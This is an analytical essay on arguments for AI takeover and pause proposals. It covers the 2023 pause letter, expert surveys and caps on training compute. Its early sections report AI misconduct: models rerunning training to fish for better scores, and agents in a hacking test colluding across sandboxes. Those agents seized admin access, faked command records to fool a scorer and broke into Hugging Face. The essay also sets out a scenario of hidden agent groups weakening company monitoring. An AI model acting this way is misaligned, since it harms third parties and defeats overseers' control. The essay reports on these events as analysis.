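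OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after correcting for the fact that its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and still didn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

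This was one research problem, and Owen and Bye add that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result is still good evidence that the feedback loop had not closed by the autumn of 2026. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and finds that agents do best where success is easy to check. Misleading write-ups also slow research, because people have to check everything. If people stop checking, such write-ups could spoil the safety research that developers hope to automate.

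### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and the three spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

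The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow this. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be sealed off from the others. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models were capable of.

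The agents shared one service, which supplied software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders there that other agents could see. It put a request for help in a folder's name. Other agents replied in the same way, and within a few hours more than 50 were taking part. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

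Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and earned a perfect score, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't obtained as intended, so hundreds of them tried to fool the scorer. One agent with a large budget handed out assignments, and others ran experiments to get results that would help the group, even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks.

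The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find out how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that people had left exposed online. By the following afternoon, about 65 hours after the first message, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 took part in the attack. Their reasoning showed they knew the attack was out of bounds but thought it would help the group.

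Much of what people could have noticed happened before the attack, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes during training, and some reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
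| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI replaced it and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face discovered the intruders and locked them out |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, linked its agents to Hugging Face and told the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its close relatives |

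### Did the break-in show that people can recover?

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI tools with much of the detective work. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them. It then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses on released products would have flagged the attack. One reading of these events is that OpenAI made avoidable mistakes in a risky test and has learned from them.

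The sequence of events is less reassuring. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, but agents built another within two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Luck may also have helped with containment. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them by chance. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

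The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They wrote down their plans openly and were aiming only for a good score on a test. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of a command they ran, but the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials meant to fool the scorer. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra judged that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expected that within six months frontier agents would be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until the group controlled the development of future AI. She doubted that people would get another warning this clear.

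In Cotra's takeover scenario, a company hands over more and more work to AI, and governments come to depend on it. That would take many months at least and offer many chances to notice. It would fit No recovery better than Speed, because the danger is that people won't notice until they can no longer act. The July incident supports her concern about people failing to notice, because agents moved in hours while staff took days, and staff who saw early signs didn't grasp their importance. It is weaker evidence about recovery, because these agents had no plan to survive being switched off.

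### What AI researchers expect

The 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite is also the largest on these questions. Katja Grace and colleagues published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with 2,778 respondents. One group estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. A different group estimated how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause it, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Although the two groups were made up of different people, the gap still suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

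The answers on timing also depend on how the question is worded. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that respondents to a question about tasks gave a 50% chance of AI doing every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

The researchers asked respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About half thought the argument had a roughly even or better chance of being broadly correct. In the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than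 humans, and a 60% chance that this would happen within thirty years.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined why experts disagree. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation and resources. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They may worry more if they learn the arguments, or people who already worry may be more likely to look for those arguments.

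None of these surveys separates a sudden takeover from a slow one. A respondent who expected people to lose control gradually over fifty years could give the same answer on extinction or disempowerment as one who expected it to happen in a week. Most of the answers also predate the developments of 2026. There are more recent opinions, such as the AI company employees' statement of July 2026, but its signers chose to sign and may not be typical.

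### What no present evidence can settle

Researchers could soon learn more about some parts of Speed by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. But estimates of r rely on past records of human researchers whose supply of chips kept growing, and r might be different once AI does the work on a fixed supply. Nobody can measure that until AI does most of the research, when any explosion would already have begun. Even an exact value for r would not show how capable an AI must be to overpower humanity.

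The no-recovery premise is harder to test because it concerns the first AI that could win, which might also be able to deceive its testers. Wijk and colleagues already had some trouble of this kind when they checked the transcripts for subtle faking. They found none but could not rule out that they had missed it, and they had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading.

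## What the 2023 pause letter assumed

The Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023 called for a pause without claiming that AI would take over suddenly or that humans would lose control permanently. The institute's staff published it eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. They had consulted the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. According to the institute's FAQ, everyone else first saw the text when asked to sign. The letter leaked before the staff could check every name, and pranksters added some people who had never signed. The letter now has 31,810 signatures.

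The institute first complained that companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked four questions without answering them. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? It said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, and that developers should build powerful AI only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive".

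The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include every important developer. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, governments would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, require watermarks on AI-generated material and make companies liable for harm. The institute pointed to limits on human cloning and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous as evidence that people can hold back a technology. Its FAQ added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

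### How much of the letter concerns takeover

Two of the letter's four questions don't concern takeover, since AI that does exactly what its owners want can spread propaganda and replace workers. The question about nonhuman minds includes the word "eventually", which would suit a process lasting decades. Losing control of civilization could be sudden or slow. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and the institute gave no estimate of how fast people might lose control or whether they could regain it.

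The footnote on AI's risks is just as mixed. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, but also a study of how language models might affect jobs and a paper on the social harms of ever-larger language models.

Of the eight premises in the takeover argument, the institute relied most on Race. It also came close to Hidden threshold when it described the largest models as unpredictable and said new abilities emerge in them. It said developers could not reliably control their models, which is weaker than the misalignment premise because a system can be unreliable without having goals of its own. On Reach, the institute wrote in its FAQ that it assumes AGI is possible and will arrive sooner than many people expected, but acknowledged that this may be wrong. It did not assert Speed or No recovery.

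The institute instead put the burden of proof on developers. It argued that the effects of powerful AI could be enormous and nobody could show that they would be good, so developers should wait until somebody could. A regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug without believing that it kills people. Similarly, someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely could still agree that companies should have to show their systems are safe.

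The weakness is that the institute set a very high standard without tying it to any particular harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, made this his main criticism in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He argued that no one can show in advance that a technology that changes a whole society will have positive effects, so the standard came close to a ban. He would have required developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and did not threaten humanity's existence, and would have left jobs out of the standard. He also thought that job losses and extinction need very different responses, but he understood why the institute had put them together, because a pause in training is a sensible first move against either.

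### Whether six months would have helped

On the sudden-takeover view, the letter's choice of GPT-4 as the limit makes more sense than the pause's six-month length. If the threshold for takeover was hidden, the obvious place to stop was GPT-4, a model that people already had and could manage. But a six-month pause would only postpone the next training run, which would be just as dangerous when it began.

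The pause might not have delayed much. Mowshowitz expected companies to spend the six months collecting data and improving their methods, then to train a model almost as advanced as the one they would have had anyway. They could also have kept improving GPT-4 and connecting it to other software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Developers have since trained many models far more capable than GPT-4 without a takeover, so the training run that a pause would have delayed was not the critical one.

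Six months would also have been too short to make superhuman AI safe. Yudkowsky guessed that would take at least thirty years. Even the institute's less ambitious goals needed more time, and the institute concedes in its FAQ that the new regulators and laws would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

The letter does, however, call for a pause of "at least" six months, and it sets that very high standard for safety protocols. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that if companies had to prove their systems safe, a temporary moratorium would be extended by default. He doubted that anyone could, within decades, rule out an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination, which is many people's main worry. The letter does not say what should happen if nobody has produced adequate protocols after six months.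 If companies could then resume, the pause was too short to matter on the sudden-takeover view, but if they had to wait for proof, it was close to the indefinite halt that Yudkowsky wanted.

A better argument for a six-month pause is that it would set a precedent for cooperation, which is almost the only reason Mowshowitz valued it. Companies often refuse to coordinate because they don't believe their rivals will, and stopping together once would make it easier to stop again when it mattered. He thought training was the right thing to practise on because it is slow and expensive and needs a lot of specialised equipment, whereas almost anybody can build on a finished model. Someone who fears a sudden takeover has good reason to want this practice early, since an emergency would leave no time for it.

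Practice also fits what the institute said it wanted. According to the FAQ, the central hope was that companies would stop racing and work out together how to proceed more safely. Six months is a realistic length for negotiations between a handful of companies. The institute also argued in the FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That was a fair answer in 2023, although by 2025 MIRI's treaty team put China only about six months behind. But a pause so short that the leading companies lose nothing is unlikely to be long enough to solve a hard research problem.

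### Why experts signed

Newspapers often treated the signatories as people who feared extinction. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), questioned some of them for *Why They're Worried*. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones connected with MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven took part, 21 in interviews and the rest through online forms. The participants included retired professors, active researchers, lawyers and company heads from five continents.

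Struckman and Kupiec report that "a large majority" of these signatories did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter suggest, and that only "a few" shared its concern with threats to humanity's existence. The researchers did not count either group. Almost none signed seriously hoping for a six-month pause, and some thought a pause was the wrong request. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", yet signed because technology leaders were publicly saying that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

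Some of them hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to push regulators to act or get the public to pay attention. They worried mostly about things that were already happening or seemed close, such as convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few companies gaining more power than most states. Most of them also mentioned jobs. Nearly all their fears stemmed from companies selling systems whose workings nobody understood, which the roboticist Alan Winfield called "just bad engineering".

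A few did reason as proponents of the takeover argument do. James Koppel, a software researcher, said that nobody should build AI more powerful than GPT-4 if there were even a 1% chance of its wiping out humanity. MIRI's treaty team later made the same kind of argument using a 10% chance. Benjamin Rosman, who studies machine learning in South Africa, worried that in some futures "you only have one shot at getting something right", which is the idea behind No recovery. But he also worried about scams, mass unemployment and the strain on democracies, so he doesn't clearly belong to either group.

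The sample is small, and three-quarters of those contacted did not take part. People with reservations may have been more willing to respond. The study is still good evidence that we can infer little about a person's view of takeover from their signature on the letter. Prominent signatories gave equally varied statements for the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to approaching aliens who might cure cancer or exterminate us. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak was concerned about criminals and about companies escaping blame, and the psychologist Gary Marcus about models that generate false information.

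Support for strict controls did not depend on fearing a takeover either. Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that doomsday was "not upon us" and that people should deal with present dangers. Yet he was one of three participants who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

### Two opposite criticisms

The first source in the institute's footnote on AI's risks was a 2021 paper, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the social and environmental costs of large language models. According to NDTV, co-author Timnit Gebru said that the institute had cited the paper for nearly the opposite of what it argued, since it warned against inflated claims about AI. Another co-author, Emily Bender, called the letter a "hot mess".

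The two women and their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell then published a joint response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that AI's harms are already real and come from the people and companies that deploy it, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, similarly said that talk of hypothetical risks distracted from enforcing the law now.

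Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that a pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computing power. It responded to the charge of ignoring present harms by saying that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and job losses, that it had supported laws against them, and that people could work on both present and future harms.

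That is true of the letter as a whole, but it does not justify the pause. GPT-4 could already write propaganda in bulk, and the institute would have left it on sale. Audits, liability and watermarks would reduce such harms far more than a limit on the next model would. It is harder to judge whether talk of future dangers distracts from present ones. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved a year later, covers both recruitment software and the largest general models, so lawmakers can at least address present and future dangers in one law.

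Yudkowsky, by contrast, objected that the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that a six-month moratorium was better than none, but that the institute had worried about the wrong thing. He thought AI that could compete with humans mattered much less than what would come after it. His colleague Nate Soares agreed that the request was too small, but signed because he saw it as a step in the right direction.

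The institute had reasons to ask for little. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, later said that many researchers and company heads privately feared for humanity's future but were afraid of ridicule. According to AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*, he said the main goal was to shift the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. A drastic demand could also have lost signatories such as Vardi, who would hardly have signed a call for airstrikes on data centres. But a bigger demand does not always reduce support. The institute's 2025 call for a ban has more than four times as many signatures as the letter.

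Bender and Yudkowsky disagree sharply about how powerful AI is likely to become, but their criticisms of the pause could both be right. Six months without larger models would not have fixed the harms of existing ones or prevented a takeover.

### What happened afterwards

No company paused. In May 2023 Altman, who had not signed the letter, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, compared the two documents. The statement described a graver danger than the letter had, but did not call for any halt.

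The institute's first explanation was competition between the companies. Its FAQ said the companies probably wanted a pause themselves but felt pressure to keep up, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. One signatory, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies had no interest in destroying the world but did not trust one another to stop. Tegmark was still blaming competition that autumn, when he described "a race to the bottom", according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*.

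A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, took a less generous view of the companies. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), he wrote that they had sped up and had shown that their main commitment was to speed and their own competitive position, so safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". The two explanations call for different remedies. Companies that want to stop but fear their rivals need a way to check that everyone else has stopped, and might then stop voluntarily, while companies that would rather keep going will stop only if a law makes them. The letter covered both cases by asking the companies first and governments second.

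Critics had doubted a voluntary pause from the start. According to Fortune (2023), Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main deep-learning team, said that no moratorium could work without government enforcement, and that governments should not halt technologies they don't understand. By September 2023 the Future of Life Institute was also concentrating on law. It wanted companies to register large amounts of computing power, and to prove that a powerful system was safe before they could get a licence to release it.

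Governments did act, though none ordered a pause. Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order, which required developers to share safety test results, the EU's AI Act, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit on AI safety. He did not say that the letter had caused any of these, and that would be hard to show. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the letter. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

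Within days of the letter's publication, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, cited it in urging governments to adopt the agency's ethical principles for AI. An American bill to stop the building of new data centres has since quoted it. The letter's idea of a slowdown that everyone can check also resembles a July 2026 request from AI company employees, who asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

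## Why an unknown danger threshold leads to caps far below the frontier

The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, but most numerical caps drafted later were lower. Two of the best-known drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the proposed limit.

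If there is a danger threshold and no one knows where it lies, the cap should be well below any training run that might be dangerous. How far below depends on where the threshold could be, how bad crossing it would be, and how quickly better methods let small runs match large ones.

### What to do about a threshold nobody can see

Suppose the smallest training run that could produce a takeover is between one and ten thousand times the size of today's largest run, and nobody has any idea where in that range it falls. Capability has tended to rise by a similar amount each time developers multiply compute by a given factor, so it makes sense to divide the range into four tenfold steps and treat each as equally likely to contain the threshold.

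If the danger threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere, on a log scale, within the next four tenfold increases in compute, the first increase has a 25% chance of crossing it. If that run turns out to be safe, three increases remain, so the next has a 33% chance. Taking smaller steps doesn't help by itself. The first doubling of compute carries a risk of about 7.5%, and the roughly 3.3 doublings in a tenfold increase add up to the same 25%. Smaller steps are safer only if developers learn between them that the threshold is near, and the premise is that they can't.

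Whether to take a step also depends on what people stand to gain. If p is the chance of crossing, G the gain from a safe scale-up and L the loss from a disaster, the step is worth taking on average when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

| Tenfold step | Chance of crossing, if earlier steps were safe | Gain needed to justify the step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | A third of the loss |
| Second | 33% | Half the loss |
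| Third | 50% | As much as the loss |
| Fourth | 100% | No gain is enough |

If a disaster would kill everyone, even the first scale-up is worth the risk only if it gains at least a third of everything humanity has. A model that made everyone permanently a tenth better off would fall well short, so the best cap is at the bottom of the range, with no scaling up. The best cap is higher when the loss is smaller. If the loss is one and a half times the gain from each scale-up, only the first two scale-ups are worth the risk.

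The prior (the starting guess about where the threshold lies) matters just as much. The prior above assumes that the threshold is certainly somewhere in the range. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, the figure MIRI's treaty team uses for extinction, would put the risk of the first step at 2.5% and of the fourth at 2.7%. Because the risk hardly rises, this person should take all four steps if each brings a gain worth more than about 2.8% of the loss, and none if each brings less than about 2.6%. Someone who thinks the threshold is more likely to lie in the later steps might instead give the four steps chances of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. If each step brings a gain worth a tenth of the loss, they should scale up once and then stop.

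A cap also only delays the gains, while extinction would rule them out permanently. If people could safely build the same system twenty years later, scaling up now would only bring its benefits twenty years sooner. That makes G much smaller and favours a low cap, provided that researchers would use the time well.

The record so far counts against the first prior. The largest known run is about 3.2 tenfold steps above GPT-3's. Someone who applied the same reasoning in 2020 to the four tenfold steps above GPT-3 would have put the chance of disaster by now at 80% from larger runs alone. If they had given even odds to that view and to there being no threshold in that range, the safe runs since then would have lowered the probability of the view with a threshold to one in six.

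Proponents can answer that GPT-3 was plainly too weak to overpower anyone, so the range should not have started there. That seems right, but it means people do know something about where the threshold is. The premise is then weaker than total ignorance. Experts can tell that some systems are far from dangerous, and they become less sure as systems improve.

### The limits people have proposed

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture and later the founder of ControlAI, wrote one of the first detailed drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It set a "Danger Threshold" at 10²¹ FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10²⁴ FLOP. Between the two, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules. Above the Moratorium Threshold, states would ban developing, possessing and using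 AI systems, which would have outlawed GPT-4.

Miotti treats compute as a stand-in for capability. He proposes that states review the limits at least once a year and expects the limits to fall as algorithms improve, but he doesn't explain why he chose 10²⁴. Hausenloy and colleagues, whose proposal *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) he drew on, say briefly that the figure suited the amount of compute frontier models were using.

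Hausenloy and colleagues would let a single multinational laboratory exceed the cap. Miotti and Akash Wasil make the same exception in *Taking control* (2023), so that one secure institution could study powerful AI without competitors. The Race premise supports this exception because a sole developer has no reason to hurry, but the hidden-threshold premise doesn't, because the institution's scientists would know no more than anyone else about which training run will be dangerous.

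Other proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge that would ban training runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reserve those above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory.

Scher and colleagues, MIRI's treaty team, explain their numbers most fully. They set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models of that size to be harmless with 2025 methods, and to leave a buffer in case methods improve. They call this choice conservative, since setting the limit too high could be catastrophic.

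Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the training run. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure partly for practical reasons. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists wouldn't exceed the threshold by accident. The same cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Models trained with around 10²² FLOP had also been harmless so far. The treaty's technical staff would test new models in this range to see whether methods were improving despite the ban, and could lower the limits if they were.

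The draft's third limit caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many are free to download. Governments can't take back the downloaded copies, but they might be able to stop anyone from improving them much.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute sets a limit a thousand times higher. He would cap the total compute that goes into a model's outputs at 10²⁷ FLOP and require reporting from 10²⁵ FLOP. He would also cap a system's speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100s. He chose 10²⁷ because it was more compute than any existing model had used, but he says a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a larger or smaller number.

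| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Oversight from | Reason for the level of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | It suited the frontier models of the time |
| MIRI, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Models that size should be harmless, even if methods improve somewhat |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | It was above every existing model |

Aguirre can accept a higher cap because he wants it only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He admits that a cap would have to be very low to be likely to prevent AGI powerful enough to do great harm. To address that danger, he relies on strict legal liability and on licences that developers would have to obtain before building the most capable systems.

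His cap is still hard to reconcile with his warning against developing a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is safe. He considers this dangerous because the system's owners will be under great pressure to use it and others may steal it. A limit of 10²⁷ leaves room to double the largest known run, and under the first prior above, that doubling has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. Licensing would have to address that risk, so regulators would have to judge a system's safety before anyone had built it.

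### Why cap training below models that already exist?

The reasoning so far supports a cap at the size of today's largest training run. Runs up to that size haven't led to a takeover, so repeating them seems to add no risk. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), one Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. MIRI's proposed ban therefore covers runs that have become routine, and MIRI needs a reason beyond the unknown threshold to justify it.

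Their reason is that a run of fixed size doesn't stay equally safe, because algorithmic progress makes it more capable. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every H months, the time before a capped run can match a larger one is:

time = H × log₂(size of the larger run ÷ cap)

At Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would match a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run after about six years, or just under nine halvings.

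The newest estimate barely changes this. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled earlier measurements for GovAI, an AI policy research institute, and estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3. That gives 6.3 years, with a range of 3.4 to 10.7. But he found that the estimates in his sources differed by a factor of ten, and some researchers think progress is much faster.

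In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy", since companies publish few training figures and benchmarks soon become too easy. Aaron Scher of MIRI gave higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, based on how quickly developers matched each level of benchmark score with less compute between 2023 and 2025. One way of averaging gave a 60-fold fall each year and another gave 16-fold. He guessed 20-fold for the following year.

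| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed for the same capability | Time for a 10²⁴ run to match one of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-month halving | 2.8-fold | 6 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 6.3 years (3.4 to 10.7) |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.7 years (1.6 to 9) |
| Scher | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.1 years (1.2 to 9) |

These times mark when the capped run would match a model that has already proved survivable, so danger would come later. If the threshold lies ten times above today's largest run, a 10²⁴ run would reach it after 8.6 years at Tadepalli's rate or 3.7 years at Ho's. A run capped at today's largest size would reach it after only 2.3 years or one year, respectively. So MIRI is right that a cap at the frontier would soon stop being effective, and the lower cap adds about three to six years.

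In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, and the buffer is worth much less if that ban works. If it held perfectly, a 10²⁴ run would never become more capable, and a cap at the frontier would be just as safe. The case for a lower cap therefore rests on doubts about the research ban, which Scher and colleagues share. They worry about sudden jumps in training efficiency as well as steady progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Three jumps that size would use up most of the buffer.

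*The Closing Window*, a 2026 MIRI paper by Peter Barnett, gives another reason to stop early: stopping too late is hard to correct. Barnett explains that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and that nobody can prove to a rival country that they have deleted every copy. Governments that stopped one run too late would have to watch small clusters everywhere, instead of a limited number of large ones. Since the point of no return may be impossible to recognise, he would rather set the limit too low.

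He also counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous one. A model would probably reach that point well before it could take over. OpenAI's agents already do a good share of the company's shorter research tasks. Barnett thought in August 2026 that existing systems were not yet dangerous by this standard. If he was wrong, even a very low limit on training would come too late to be enough.

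### Whether a low cap would itself slow progress

The estimates in the table come from years when developers were training ever larger models. A cap would prevent that, which might slow progress.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested older and newer training methods side by side in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that the gain from better algorithms depended heavily on the size of the training run. The best-known earlier estimate was a 22,000-fold gain over ten years. In a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips over the same period. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the progress that seems to come from many inventions may come from a couple that help more as runs grow.

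If that pattern continues, a cap removes the conditions that make better methods worthwhile. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version in which capabilities stop improving once compute stops growing. It also raises the opposite possibility, that researchers limited to small runs would get better at using them, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

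Counting on a slowdown is risky for two reasons. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated their results to runs 100,000 times larger. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is larger still, and may already be large enough to get most of the benefit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various caps, and concluded that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

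So the limit would have to keep falling. At Tadepalli's rate, governments would need to cut the cap by a factor of 2.7 each year to hold capability steady, and within five years it would reach 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips can do in a week. At Ho's rate, the cap would reach that level in two years. Miotti's yearly conference could probably keep pace. MIRI's draft allows faster changes, since the head of its technical body could change a limit at once, subject to approval by the leading states after thirty days. But neither could make small clusters easy to find. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable at some point if algorithms keep improving, for example if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Aguirre likewise expects his caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

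### Is training compute the right thing to limit?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) adds that researchers have a strong incentive to get the same results with less compute, so a fixed threshold soon goes out of date.

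Good examples support her view. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It surpasses people at its task, yet a training run that size would be far below even the level at which MIRI's inspectors would take an interest. A specialised program for designing viruses might also fall below that level. General models also differ in how much compute they need to reach similar performance. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and Ho notes that it performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute.

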